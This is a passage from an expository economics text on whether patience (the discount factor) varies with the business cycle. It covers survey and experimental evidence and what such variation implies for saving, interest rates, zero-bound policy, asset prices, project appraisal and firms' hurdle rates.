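The most direct evidence on economic conditions comes from *Becoming Sensitive* (Jetter, Magnusson and Roth, 2020), which studied 22,579 Australians in up to eleven surveys between 2002 and 2015. When unemployment rose in a region, men there became more impatient and more averse to risk, but only from the 2008 financial crisis onwards. Women showed no such change. The result holds after controlling for each person's job, income and wealth, so the men's own job losses do not fully explain it.

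The pattern is consistent with a discount factor that depends on the state of the economy, but it may also reflect men's worries about their jobs or access to credit that their current income does not capture. If each level of unemployment had its own discount factor, the relation should also have appeared before 2008, and it did not. Perhaps the crisis changed how men respond to unemployment, in which case a model with only "expansion" and "recession" as its states leaves out an important change.

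A long-running Dutch survey provides similar but weaker evidence. Average patience was higher when the economy grew faster, but individuals' patience was not clearly related to their own social and economic circumstances. Income groups also reacted quite differently to economic conditions, so using a single discount factor for everyone in a recession may hide considerable differences between them.

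Krupka and Stephens (2013), in *The stability of measured time preferences*, followed American households in the 1970s and found that measured discount rates moved with inflation and household income. They think people's answers reflect the interest rate at which they can borrow and lend, which is a reason for caution about all such surveys. A person with a constant β will ask for more dollars next year if prices are rising faster, because each dollar will buy less. Dean and Sautmann list five studies that link measured patience to people's finances and three that find no link.

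Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls the loss of income. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* describes an experiment designed to separate discounting from the need for cash. It starts from the example of Ethiopians whose measured discount rates were high after a drought, but who may just have needed money for food. The experiment found that losing income raised discount rates. This is evidence that losing income, as distinct from having a low income, affects discounting itself, but a loss in a laboratory is far smaller and shorter than one in a recession.

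Stress could link the findings from the laboratory, the earthquake and the business cycle. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) reviewed evidence that poverty causes stress and low mood, which may lead people to make short-sighted decisions. Fisher similarly held that poverty weakens foresight and self-control. However, the payday study found no difference in memory, attention or the quality of people's decisions, even though the before-payday group in a second survey worried more about money. If stress is the mechanism, a few days of worry may not be enough to have an effect.

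The Italian evidence applies only partly to ordinary recessions. It makes it more plausible that β can change in adults and that the change can affect saving as well as survey answers. But the earthquake was a sudden threat to life, while a recession builds over months and mainly threatens jobs. The spending estimates also come from households with savings, whereas much of the harm from recessions falls on households without them.

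The affected households also saved less for seven years, which is too long for a business-cycle model, where patience recovers with the economy. Their behavior looks more like a one-time shift in the discount factor than like the running example, in which the household regains its patience when the recession ends.

The sign test would be difficult to apply to a recession. Incomes fall in a recession, so consumption may fall even if β falls too. Interest rates usually change as well, which can itself raise or lower consumption. Researchers would have to compare households whose incomes and interest rates had changed in the same way but whose exposure to bad economic news differed. Molnar and colleagues suggest instead asking people in a single survey both how they would choose between dated payments and how much they would spend in a hypothetical situation. That situation could be a recession,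 though people may not predict their own behaviour well.

### Halevy's repeated choices

Testing whether people stick to their plans requires asking them again later, as Halevy did with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, 117 in the main experiment and 59 in a second. The students first chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. At the same session, they made the same choices with both payments delayed by four more weeks. Four weeks later, when the earlier of these payments had become immediate, they chose again. In the second experiment, the wait between sessions was five weeks.

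These three sets of answers correspond to the three questions behind Halevy's theorem. A student's preferences are stationary if the two sets from the first session match, and time-consistent if the later answers match the earlier ones about the same dates. The students attended class every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

| Students' choices | Main experiment | Second experiment |
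|---|---|---|
| Consistent and stationary | 41 | 22 |
| Consistent but not stationary | 15 | 3 |
| Inconsistent but stationary | 25 | 12 |
| Inconsistent but time-invariant | 12 | 6 |
| Inconsistent, with neither property | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 25 of the 61 inconsistent students had stationary preferences, as did 12 of the 34 in the second. Ignoring differences of one dollar, the smallest step on the list, changes the figures to 24 of 47 and 10 of 26. Halevy summarises the share as about half. Inconsistency is usually explained by a fixed bias towards the present, which requires preferences that are time-invariant but not stationary, with extra impatience for immediate payments. Only 3 students in the main experiment and 5 in the second had such preferences.

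Current-rate discounting predicts stationary but inconsistent choices if a student's state changes between the sessions. But period-by-period discounting can produce almost the same pattern over so short a time. If a student's state rarely changes within four weeks, the expected discount factor for a week next month is nearly the same as the factor for this week. The first two sets of answers then agree to the nearest dollar, and the third differs if the state has changed in the meantime. The experiment therefore does not favour either form of discounting.

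The size of the changes also makes a shift in pure time preference unlikely. In the running example, the household would want about 6 cents extra to wait a week for $100 in an expansion and 20 cents in a recession. Both amounts are far below the one-dollar steps on Halevy's list. The students in the main experiment wanted an average of $3.68 to wait a week at the first session and $4.92 at the second. Even the lower figure compounds to an annual rate of more than 500%.

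Halevy suggests changing liquidity as one explanation, since some students may have run out of cash by the second session. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two lists that offered $100 immediately, and only 4 of them gave the same answers at both sessions. Ten of them were among the students who were stationary but inconsistent, a group that also numbered 25. Most of the students in that second group became less patient than they had planned to be, as they would if their money was running down during the term.

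Liquidity may not explain all of the inconsistency. Of the 53 students who had stationary preferences and never took all the immediate payments, 15 were still inconsistent. Some of these 15 may have been somewhat short of money, since a student can be short of money without taking every immediate payment, but Halevy did not observe the students' bank balances.

A field study by Giné, Goldberg and colleagues in Malawi gives some reason to doubt that liquidity is the main cause. Participants could revise their earlier decisions about when to receive money, and revisions towards earlier payment had little relation to household shocks. In Mali, however, such shocks clearly affected how long people were willing to wait. A better test of whether β follows the economy would be to give the same people choices over work instead of money, once in an expansion and once in a recession.

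## Saving, interest rates and investment over the business cycle

A household that becomes less patient can spend more by saving less or by borrowing. A whole economy can't do this as easily, because one person's borrowing is another's lending. If everyone becomes less patient at once, the interest rate has to rise until the amount people want to spend matches the goods available, and investment falls. Several well-known models of deep slumps assume the opposite, a sudden rise in patience, which does the most harm when the central bank can't cut interest rates any further.

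### The condition for optimal saving

Suppose the household consumes one unit less this year, lends it at the interest rate r and consumes the proceeds next year. Its utility falls now by u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, which is the utility of one extra unit. Next year it gains (1 + r) × u′(c′), where c′ is next year's consumption, and it discounts this gain by today's factor. If the plan is already the best one, neither this change nor its reverse can be worthwhile, so

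u′(c) = β(z) × (1 + r) × E[ u′(c′) ]

This is the Euler equation for period-by-period discounting. Only today's discount factor appears, because the household moves a unit of consumption by only one year. Later factors still matter because they affect next year's consumption. If the household discounts at the current rate and foresees that it will change its mind, the equation has an extra term, because a later self may spend the savings in a way that today's self dislikes.

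Linear utility is unsuitable here because the household would want to postpone all or none of its consumption. With logarithmic utility, u′(c) is 1/c.

### When patience falls

In an economy of identical households that produces 100 units every year and has nothing to invest in, consumption is 100 both this year and next, so the Euler equation reduces to 1 = β(z) × (1 + r). The interest rate is 3.1% in an expansion and 11.1% in a recession. When a recession arrives, households want to consume more than 100 at the old interest rate. Because output is fixed, the rate rises until they want to consume only 100.

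Investment gives the economy another way to adjust. Suppose that next year's output is A × k^(1/3), where A is a constant and k is this year's investment, which wears out within a year. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to invest the share 1 − 1/b(z) of output, where

b(z) = 1 + (β(z)/3) × E[ b(z′) ]

and b(z) measures how much a proportional rise in output adds to lifetime utility. In the running example, the share is 32.2% in an expansion and 30.3% in a recession. The table assumes that output is 100 this year in either state, with A chosen to make the interest rate 5% in an expansion.

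| | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption this year | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Investment this year | 32.2 | 30.3 |
| Interest rate | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Output next year | 101.4 | 99.4 |

The less patient household consumes 1.9 units more. Saving is the output it does not consume, so saving and investment fall by the same amount. With less capital, the last unit invested earns more, and the interest rate rises to match. Next year's output is 2% lower. In practice, investment may respond more slowly because many firms seldom revise their hurdle rates.

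A fall in patience alone does not look much like a recession, because consumption rises in the table but usually falls in a recession. The match is closer if output falls too. If output drops to 95, consumption falls by 2.4% to 66.2 and investment by 10.5% to 28.8. With constant patience, both would have fallen by 5%. In real economies, too, investment fluctuates more than output and consumption less, as Vasilev (2022) notes in *A Real-Business-Cycle Model with Endogenous Discounting and a Government Sector*. However, the interest rate in this example would rise to 13%, whereas central banks usually cut rates in a recession.

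### When patience rises and interest rates cannot fall

The household that is more patient in recessions has a discount factor of 0.95 in an expansion and 1.03 in a recession. If output is fixed and there is nothing to invest in, the interest rate is 5.3% in an expansion and −2.9% in a recession. These are real rates, meaning the nominal rate that a bank quotes minus expected inflation. A central bank cannot push nominal rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If nobody expects inflation, the real rate in a recession stays near zero, about three points too high.

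Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2011), in *When Is the Government Spending Multiplier Large?*, analyze an economy without investment, where total saving must be zero. At an interest rate of zero, the newly patient households still want to save. Only a fall in income can make them stop wanting to save, because people who are temporarily poorer try to save less. Weak demand also lowers firms' costs and prices, and people come to expect further deflation, which raises the real interest rate. Households then want to save even more, so output falls further.

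This feedback can be much larger than the original shock. *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003), written when Japan's overnight rate had been close to zero for most of four years, describes the shock as a fall in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would keep output at its normal level. A rise in patience can lower this rate. In the paper's example, the natural rate drops to −2% a year and has a 10% chance each quarter of returning to +4%. If the central bank aims for zero inflation, output falls 14% below normal and prices fall by 10% a year.

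Deflation causes most of that loss. Without it, the real rate would be zero, which is 0.5 percentage points a quarter too high. In Eggertsson and Woodford's calibration, this lowers spending by 0.25% for each quarter that people expect it to last, or 2.5% over the expected ten quarters. Expected deflation raises the real rate to about 9.5% a year, which increases the loss to 14%.

A higher inflation target reduces the output loss. At a target of 1%, the loss is 7%, with 4% deflation. At 2% there is no loss, because a nominal rate of zero then gives the real rate of −2% that the economy needs. But a permanent 2% target has drawbacks in normal times, so Eggertsson and Woodford recommend a promise to keep interest rates low for a while after the natural rate has recovered. If people believe the promise, they will expect a small boom later and spend more now, but Christiano and colleagues doubt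 that a central bank can easily make it credible.

"When Is the Government Spending Multiplier Large?" studies how much output rises for each extra unit that the government spends. In the paper's simple model, this multiplier is 1.05 in normal times, partly because the central bank raises interest rates in response to the spending. When the nominal rate is stuck at zero, extra government spending raises expected inflation but not the nominal rate, so the real rate falls and private spending rises too.

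| When the extra spending takes place | Effect on output today, per unit |
|---|---|
| In normal times | 1.05 |
| At once, at the zero bound | 3.7 |
| One quarter later, if still at the zero bound | 1.5 |
| Two quarters later, if still at the zero bound | 1.44 |
| Only after the zero bound has ceased to bind | 0.46 |

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. In a larger model that also includes investment and consumption habits, if spending stays high for twelve quarters and the nominal rate does not change, the multiplier is about 1.6 at first and 2.3 at its peak. Other economists have found small multipliers at the zero bound, even in the same basic model, which can have several equilibria.

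The effect of greater patience on investment also reverses at the zero bound. Normally, greater patience lowers the interest rate and raises investment. But when deflation drives the real rate up, investment falls while people want to save more, so output has to fall further to make saving equal investment. Christiano and colleagues find that investment makes the zero bound less likely to bind, but makes the slump worse when it does.

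### More patient or less patient in a slump?

The zero-bound models rely on people becoming more patient in bad times. Most of the evidence suggests that hardship makes people less patient, though the tsunami study in Sri Lanka is an exception. The assumed changes are also large. Braun and Waki (2010) report that an earlier version of the model by Christiano and colleagues used a shock of 5% a year to the discount rate. In the running example, the discount rate instead rises by 8 points in a recession, which would raise the natural rate and keep the economy away from the zero bound.

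Under Uzawa preferences, as in the zero-bound models, people become more patient as their consumption falls. Vasilev defends this as realistic, arguing that wealthier people are more impatient, and tests it in a model of Bulgaria from 1999 to 2018. Households in the model take into account that consuming more makes them less patient, so in good times they limit their consumption and invest more. As a result, consumption is smoother than in the data and investment is more volatile. With a constant discount factor, both are more volatile than in the data. These results support the assumption only weakly at best.

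Christiano and colleagues say that their shock represents "a temporary rise in agents' propensity to save". People may save more for reasons other than patience, such as fear. Suppose a household with a discount factor of β = 0.97 would normally consume 100 next year, but in a recession has a 10% chance of losing a job and consuming only 90, a drop close to what Molnar and colleagues estimate for the first year of unemployment in Italy. With logarithmic utility, the risk raises expected marginal utility, E[u′(c′)], by 1.1%, so the household saves as if β had risen to 0.981. With the more risk-averse utility function c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) and γ = 5, the increase is 6.9%, and the household saves as if β were 1.04.

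Fear of unemployment can therefore produce a shock as large as these models need, but only if people strongly dislike risk. Patience can also fall at the same time. If β drops to 0.90 in the recession, the same household with γ = 5 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.96, almost the same as in an expansion.

Tighter credit can explain the conflict more directly because it distorts the two kinds of evidence in opposite directions. Suppose a household with logarithmic utility and β = 0.97 earns 90 this year, expects to earn 100 next year, and faces an interest rate of 3.1%. It would like to borrow about 5 units to even out its consumption, but the bank refuses, so the household consumes 90 this year and 100 next year.

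Like the households in Mali, this one will look very impatient in a survey about sums of money. Its true discount factor is 0.97, but its answers will suggest a factor of 0.97 × 90/100 = 0.87. An economist who has only data on spending and interest rates, and who ignores the credit limit, will solve the Euler equation for β and get (1/90) ÷ (1.031 × 1/100) = 1.08, which makes the household look improbably patient.

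Credit limits can make spending look patient, but Molnar and colleagues point out that they can also make it look impatient, for example when people who may be unable to borrow pay little attention to interest rates in the distant future. Still, the first case shows that survey evidence of impatience and a high estimated β are compatible in a slump.

If fear and tight credit are the real causes of the extra saving, the β in a zero-bound model no longer measures patience. Unemployment insurance or easier credit would then reduce the shock itself, which neither would do if people had simply come to care more about the future. A true fall in patience during the slump would help a little by offsetting some of that saving.

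### Inequality of wealth

Economists also use varying patience to explain why wealth is so unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one household owns everything. It is around 0.8 for wealth in the United States, but about 0.4 in Aiyagari's standard 1994 model, where households differ only in their luck with wages. In 1998, Krusell and Smith brought the model closer to the data by letting discount factors differ between households and change over time.

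Small differences in patience between households add up if they last. With logarithmic utility and an interest rate of 3.1%, a household that lives off its savings keeps its wealth constant if its discount factor is 0.97. With a factor of 0.96, it loses 1% a year and has 73% of its wealth left after thirty years. With a factor of 0.90, it has only 11% left. If the differences are permanent and there is no wage risk, the most patient household ends up with all the wealth. A discount factor that follows the business cycle doesn't create these wealth gaps by itself, because it makes all households more or less patient at the same time.

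The case for patience as the main cause has since weakened. In *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality*, Hubmer, Krusell and Smith (2020) let rich households earn higher and more variable returns, as Swedish records show they do. Their model then nearly matches American wealth inequality without any differences in patience. It puts slightly too much wealth at the very top, so they reduce the variation in returns and add a small amount of variation in β to compensate. They attribute most of the rise in inequality since about 1980, when the richest 1% owned around a quarter of all wealth, to less progressive taxes rather than to patience.

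### Share prices

Stocks have earned far more than safe assets, and the usual explanation is that they are risky because they do badly when consumption is low. But stock returns are only weakly linked to consumption. By one calculation for the United States, investors would need a risk-aversion coefficient of 379 for this risk to explain the gap in returns, and economists usually consider anything above about 10 implausible.

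In *Valuation Risk and Asset Pricing*, Albuquerque, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2012) propose that stocks are risky because patience changes. The field in the running example yields 1 unit a year in both expansions and recessions, but if its owner can never sell it, it is worth 21.36 in an expansion and 18.89 in a recession, a fall of 12%. A one-year bond held to maturity carries no such risk. The longer an asset lasts, the more its price depends on future patience, and investors demand a higher return for bearing this risk, which Albuquerque and colleagues call valuation risk.

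"Valuation Risk and Asset Pricing" accounts for the equity premium in American data for 1929 to 2011 with a risk-aversion coefficient of only about 1.5. Nearly all of the premium comes from valuation risk. The model also explains why stock returns are only weakly correlated with consumption growth and why long-term bonds yield more than short-term ones. It works only with Epstein–Zin preferences. Under ordinary discounted utility, valuation risk has a negligible effect on the premium because investors want compensation only for losses that coincide with low consumption.

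de Groot, Richter and Throckmorton (2022), in *Valuation risk revalued*, trace much of this success to a detail of the formula. Epstein–Zin utility combines today's consumption and future utility with weights of 1 − β and β. In the usual version, a shock to patience changes the second weight but not the first, so the two no longer add up to 1. The sum is then raised to the power 1/(1 − 1/ψ), which is enormous when ψ is close to 1.

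Someone with β = 0.99 who will consume 1 unit in every period forever has a lifetime utility of 1. A one-off 1% rise in the weight on the future raises this to 1.23 if ψ is 1.05 but lowers it to 0.83 if ψ is 0.95, even though consumption is unchanged. Kruger (2018), in *High Aversion to Stochastic Time Preference Shocks and Counterfactual Long-Run Risk*, makes the related criticism that aversion to valuation risk becomes infinite as ψ approaches 1.

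De Groot and colleagues reduce the weight on the present whenever the weight on the future rises, which keeps lifetime utility at 1 in the example. In a simple model, valuation risk then explains little, and the required risk aversion is again implausibly high. In a richer model, valuation risk accounts for about 40% of the premium but makes the riskless interest rate fluctuate too much. When the model must match the behaviour of that rate, the share drops to about 5%.

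The interest rate was already a weak point in the original study. Changes in expected returns above the riskless rate account for practically all the variation in American price–dividend ratios, but for only 41% of it in the best version of the model by Albuquerque and colleagues. Changes in the riskless rate account for another 32% in the model, an effect not seen in the data. If patience varies enough to move share prices a great deal, it should also move interest rates a great deal. Varying patience still improves the fit of every model that de Groot and colleagues estimate and helps to explain why long-term bonds yield more, but the equity premium itself probably has other causes.

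Share prices also conflict with the zero-bound models. If people become more patient in a slump, long-lived assets such as shares should become more valuable, other things being equal, but share prices tend to be low in recessions. A fall in patience would fit this pattern better, although lower expected profits or greater fear of losses would fit it too.

### Fluctuations in consumption

Shocks to patience also appear in models that try to explain all the main fluctuations in an economy. Stachurski and Zhang cite two examples. Primiceri and colleagues argued in 2006 that shocks to people's willingness to shift spending between periods are a key source of economic fluctuations. In 2008, Justiniano and Primiceri attributed a large part of the volatility of US consumption to variation in the discount factor.

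The Euler equation helps to explain these results. When consumption jumps without a matching change in income prospects or interest rates, a change in β can always account for the jump, which a model with constant β cannot explain.

### Are the shocks just a name for what the models miss?

That flexibility is the main objection to the whole approach. Rearranging the Euler equation gives

β(z) = u′(c) ÷ ( (1 + r) × E[ u′(c′) ] )

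Some value of β will fit any path of consumption and interest rates. The household that could not borrow appeared to have a discount factor of 1.08, but an economist who called this a patience shock would have mislabeled the effect of the credit limit. De Groot and colleagues acknowledge that patience shocks are latent in nearly all the asset-pricing studies, including their own, which means that researchers infer them from the data the model is meant to explain. Cochrane similarly argues that calling high share prices a bubble can only mean that the discount rate is "too low" relative to some theory.

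The objection is strongest when a shock has to explain only one series. Albuquerque and colleagues reply that their shock has to fit several at once, including share prices, stock returns and interest rates. They also check the model against yields on long-term bonds, which they did not use to estimate it. Having to fit several series is a real constraint. The fall from 40% to 5% when de Groot and colleagues added the interest rate would not have happened if the shock could fit anything.

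For some questions, the cause of the shock hardly matters. In the simple model by Christiano and colleagues, the multiplier at the zero bound depends on how long people expect the shock to last, not on its size. Eggertsson and Woodford's advice to central banks depends on the path of the natural rate, whatever moved it. The cause matters more for questions about welfare, or about policies that might remove it. If people save because they fear unemployment, a model that treats this as a taste for saving will understate the value of protecting them from it.

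The most convincing reply would be to measure patience without inferring it from asset prices. In 2019, Chen and Yang used changes in American life expectancy as a proxy for shocks to patience, but this captures the risk of death rather than pure time preference.

Molnar and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they observe both the earthquake and people's stated patience. The fall in stated patience would move a household from the middle of the Italian distribution to the bottom quarter. Taken at face value, a drop in the discount factor from 0.92 to 0.865 raises the discount rate by about 7 percentage points a year. This is as large as the shocks in the macroeconomic models, so shocks of that size are not obviously absurd. But stated patience fell, so the finding does not support the rise in β that the zero-bound models assume.

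## Appraising projects when the discount rate depends on the state

A firm or government appraises a project by comparing its cost with the present value of its benefits. If patience falls in a recession, a project can pass this test one year and fail it the next, even though the project hasn't changed. The two valuations may differ slightly or greatly, depending on whether the appraiser allows for the recession to end.

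### A flood barrier in the running example

Suppose a government has the household's discount factors and can build a flood barrier that yields 1 unit a year for ever, starting next year. If it discounts period by period, the barrier is worth next year's unit plus whatever the barrier will be worth next year, both multiplied by today's factor:

V(E) = 0.97 × [1 + 0.85·V(E) + 0.15·V(R)]

V(R) = 0.90 × [1 + 0.40·V(E) + 0.60·V(R)]

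The solution is V(E) = 20.4 and V(R) = 17.9. If the government instead applies today's discount rate to all future years, the value in each state satisfies V = β × (1 + V) with that state's β, so the barrier is worth β/(1 − β). Using the long-run average factor of 0.951 in the same formula gives one value for both states.

| Discounting | Value in an expansion | Value in a recession |
|---|---|---|
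| Period by period | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| At the current rate | 32.3 | 9.0 |
| At the average factor | 19.4 | 19.4 |

If the barrier costs 19, a government that discounts period by period approves it only in an expansion, while one that uses the average factor always approves it. If it costs 25, only a government that discounts at the current rate approves it, and only in an expansion.

That government may not finish the barrier. Suppose it pays 12.5 this year and 12.5 next year, and the benefits start a year after the second payment. In an expansion it values the payments at 24.6 and the benefits at 31.4, so it starts building. If a recession arrives next year, it values the benefits at 9.0, which is less than the second payment, and it abandons the half-built barrier. A government that foresees this will still start, but its expected gain drops from 6.7 to 3.9 if it cannot resume the work later.

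### The value of waiting

A project can pass the test and still be worth postponing. Suppose the barrier costs 17 and the economy is in a recession. A government that discounts period by period gains 17.9 − 17 = 0.9 by building now. If it waits for an expansion, it will gain 20.4 − 17 = 3.4 when it builds. The value today of waiting, W, satisfies

W = 0.90 × [0.40 × 3.36 + 0.60·W]

which gives W = 2.6, almost three times the gain from building at once.

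In a recession, the government does better by waiting because it discounts the cost as well as the benefits. Delaying a payment of 17 by a year lowers its present value by 1.7, and the government loses only one unit of benefit next year, worth 0.9. In an expansion, the same delay saves 0.5 and loses 0.97, so the government should build immediately.

In a recession, the saving and the loss are equal at a cost of 9.0. The government should postpone any barrier that costs more, even though barriers costing up to 17.9 pass the ordinary test. The threshold of 9.0 is also the barrier's value at the current rate, because the decision to wait one more year depends only on this year's discount factor.

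The calculation assumes that the cost stays the same and that the opportunity does not disappear. Builders may charge less in a recession, when they have idle workers and machines. If the barrier costs 17 in an expansion but less than about 15.3 in a recession, the saving of more than about 10% outweighs the effect of the lower discount factor, and the government should build during the recession.

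### Common errors in appraisal

The most damaging error is to use today's discount rate for every year. A government that does this when it means to discount period by period overvalues the barrier by 59% in an expansion and undervalues it by half in a recession. The constant rates that give the correct values are 1/20.4 = 4.9% in an expansion and 1/17.9 = 5.6% in a recession. These differ by only 0.7 percentage points, although the rates for the coming year differ by 8 points.

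Another error is to average discount rates instead of discount factors. The long-run average of the household's two rates is 5.3%, which makes the barrier worth 18.9. The average factor makes it worth 19.4, so a barrier costing 19 is worth building only under the second calculation. The gap is much larger when the uncertainty is permanent. If the government will draw one of the two factors and keep it permanently, the barrier is worth 26.0 before the draw, and averaging the rates understates that value by more than a quarter.

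Appraisers also make mistakes when they use a project's average payoff and ignore the states in which it pays. Suppose a relief fund pays 1 unit in every recession year and nothing in an expansion. Starting from an expansion, the fund is worth 5.1. Multiplying each year's expected payment by that year's average discount factor gives 5.3, which is too high because recession years tend to follow other recession years, and discounting is heavier in recessions.

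This assumes that a unit of money is worth the same in both states. If people have logarithmic utility and consume 100 in an expansion but 90 in a recession, an extra unit is worth 11% more in a recession, and the fund is worth 5.7. So a modest fall in consumption is enough to reverse the direction of the error. If appraisers lower the value of such a fund because people are impatient in recessions, but ignore that people are also poorer then, they will reject worthwhile projects.

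Finally, an appraiser can easily count risk twice. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) explain that an appraiser can allow for risk either in the benefits or in the discount rate. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 100 in ten years, the riskless rate is 2% and the project's risk premium is 1%. Discounting 100 at 3% gives 74.4. The appraiser can instead replace the risky 100 with the certain amount that would be equally good, 90.7, and discount that at 2%, which also gives 74.4. Discounting the 90.7 at 3% deducts for the same risk twice and gives only 67.5.

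The same mistake can arise even when there is no risk. British guidance used to discount health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, on the argument that health does not lose value as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom recommend converting health into money, with a value that might grow by about 2% a year, and then discounting it at the ordinary rate. The two methods give almost the same answer, but an appraiser who both raised the value of health each year and used the lower rate would count the effect twice.

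### A separate rate for each horizon

Ang and Liu (2003), in *How to Discount Cashflows with Time-Varying Expected Returns*, offer a way to avoid several of these errors while keeping the usual division of labour, in which one person forecasts the payoffs and another chooses the discount rate. They replace the single rate with a separate one for each horizon. Let μₜ be the return that the market requires over the year that starts at date t, and Dₙ the payoff in year n. The rate for horizon n, μ(n), is the solution to

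E[ e^(−μ₀) × e^(−μ₁) × … × e^(−μₙ₋₁) × Dₙ ] = E[Dₙ] × e^(−n·μ(n))

The left-hand side is the correct value, which accounts for every path of required returns and the payoff on that path. The right-hand side is the expected payoff, discounted at one rate. μ(n) therefore already includes any tendency for the payoff to be high when required returns are high, so the forecaster needs to supply only the expected payoff.

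Ang and Liu apply this to the market's required return, but it works equally well for the household's discount factors. The table shows the yearly rates for three payoffs that all arrive in two years, when the economy starts in an expansion.

| Payoff in two years | Expected payoff | Value today | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0.9307 | 3.7% |
| 1 if the economy is then in an expansion | 0.7825 | 0.7322 | 3.4% |
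| 1 if the economy is then in a recession | 0.2175 | 0.1985 | 4.7% |

For a sure payoff, these are the average yearly rates derived earlier for the switching household. For a payoff that depends on the state, the rate also depends on the path the economy is likely to take to that state. A government would therefore need one schedule of rates for ordinary projects and others for projects whose benefits come mostly in good or mostly in bad years.

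In Ang and Liu's own model, the required return is the riskless interest rate plus a premium for risk. This premium is the extra return investors expect from the stock market, multiplied by how strongly the project's returns move with the market. Finance textbooks call this sensitivity "beta", which is unrelated to the discount factor β. The interest rate, the market's premium and the sensitivity all change over time. Ang and Liu estimate how each depends on last year's values of several variables, including inflation and consumption relative to wealth, and derive a formula for μ(n) from those estimates.

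They used the model to value a claim to an expected $1 a year forever, at the required returns of groups of American stocks in December 2000. The model's expected returns were unusually low then, so the discount rates rose with the horizon. An appraiser who used one constant rate would have undervalued the claim by 15% on average across ten groups of stocks sorted by the ratio of book value to market value, and by 17% on average across industries. The largest error, 58%, was for shipbuilding, whose sensitivity to the market was 0.63 at the time, compared with 1.06 over the whole period, so the constant rate was far too high.

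The direction of these errors is specific to that date. When required returns are unusually high, as they tend to be in recessions, a constant rate will usually overvalue a project. The size of the errors is also uncertain, because Ang and Liu's discount rates depend on a rather weak forecast of the market's premium. They predict the premium from the interest rate and the ratio of consumption to wealth, and neither has a statistically clear effect over one year in their data.

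They find, more generally, that changes in the market's premium matter most for payoffs in the near future, because only about half of any departure from the usual premium is left after a year. Changes in interest rates and in a project's sensitivity last longer and matter more for distant payoffs.

### Firms rarely change their hurdle rates

In company reports and surveys, most firms give a single hurdle rate, based on a typical project, rather than a schedule of rates. According to standard theory, this rate should equal the firm's cost of capital (the return its lenders and shareholders require) and so move one for one with it.

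Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, tested this with transcripts of the quarterly calls in which managers answer analysts' questions. They collected 7,000 statements about hurdle rates and the cost of capital from 3,000 firms in 20 countries. Firms appear to use these figures when making decisions, since those that raise their hurdle rate invest less the following year.

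Firms change their hurdle rates by only 0.25 percentage points on average when their cost of capital changes by one point. Hurdle rates barely respond within two years, and most firms change theirs less than once in five years. Gormsen and Huber describe the long-run response as close to one for one, but in their chart it is only about 0.6 points even when a firm's two observations are twelve or more years apart.

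Managers are at least partly aware of market conditions, since about 65% of firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital over one to two years, but only about 15% change the hurdle rate. As the cost of capital fell between 2002 and 2020, the average gap between the two at American firms widened from 3 to 5 percentage points. Gormsen and Huber calculate that this gap accounts for much of an investment shortfall that had reached 20% of the US capital stock by 2019, relative to a standard model's prediction.

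In the running example, a fixed hurdle rate leads to mistakes over a much wider range of returns for short-lived projects than for long-lived ones. Suppose the household owns a firm that always requires 5.2%. A barrier that costs 19 and yields 1 a year for ever returns 5.3%, so the firm builds it in either state. In a recession the household would want at least 5.6%, so building the barrier is a mistake, but the loss is only 1.1. The firm makes the right decision in both states on long-lived projects that return less than 4.9% or more than 5.6%. For a project that pays off after one year, the household wants 3.1% in an expansion and 11.1% in a recession, so the firm can make mistakes over a much wider range of returns.

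A high hurdle rate can also roughly account for the value of waiting. In a recession, the barrier is worth building at once only if it costs less than 9.0, a return of at least 11.1%. If the firm could never build it later, a return of 5.6% would be enough. Gormsen and Huber find that the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital is wider in firms with little competition. Such firms can postpone a project without losing it to a rival, so part of the gap may be sensible, though market power could also widen the gap in other ways.

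Fukui, Gormsen and Huber (2024), in *Sticky Discount Rates*, suggest three reasons managers might keep a discount rate fixed. If headquarters revised the rate often, divisions might spend their time lobbying over it instead of looking for good projects. A fixed rate also stops managers from gradually lowering the standard for projects to build a larger company. And small firms may not want to keep re-estimating a cost of capital that nobody can observe directly. Firms with several divisions, little competition or a small size change their rates less often, as these explanations imply.

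Firms lose a moderate amount of value by keeping their discount rate fixed for long periods. In simulations by Fukui and colleagues, a firm that has a 1% chance each quarter of revising its rate is worth 4.4% less than one that always uses the current cost of capital. A firm with a 20% chance loses almost nothing. They point out that rivalry between divisions can cost a firm 10% of its value, so a fixed rate could be worthwhile if it prevented such conflict, but they do not show that it does.

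### What sticky hurdle rates do to investment and monetary policy

Firms state their hurdle rates in nominal terms, without subtracting inflation. If a firm keeps its hurdle rate at 12% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, its real hurdle rate falls from about 10% to about 9%, and more projects pass. In 2021 and 2022, the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices rose by about one percentage point, as did the nominal cost of capital. The average hurdle rate in the data collected by Fukui and colleagues hardly changed, so in real terms it fell by about one percentage point.

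Fukui and colleagues then compared firms that seldom change their hurdle rate with other firms in the same country. When expected inflation was one point higher, the investment rate of the firms with sticky rates was about 3.3 points higher relative to the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.6. But the difference appears only in periods when the sticky firms had left their hurdle rates unchanged, which supports the paper's explanation. If these firms simply did better in inflationary times, the difference should also appear when they had just revised their rates.

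In the earlier two-state economy, a fall in patience raised consumption but reduced investment. Sticky hurdle rates change this result in Fukui and colleagues' model of the whole economy. The extra spending raises expected inflation, which lowers firms' real hurdle rates. Higher interest rates do little to offset this, because few firms raise their hurdle rates in response. Consumption and investment therefore rise together, as they usually do in economic expansions.

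This removes one difficulty for models driven by changes in patience but makes another worse. A fall in patience now produces a boom in both consumption and investment, whereas both fall in a recession. To explain a recession this way, a modeller has to assume that people become more patient, which most of the evidence contradicts.

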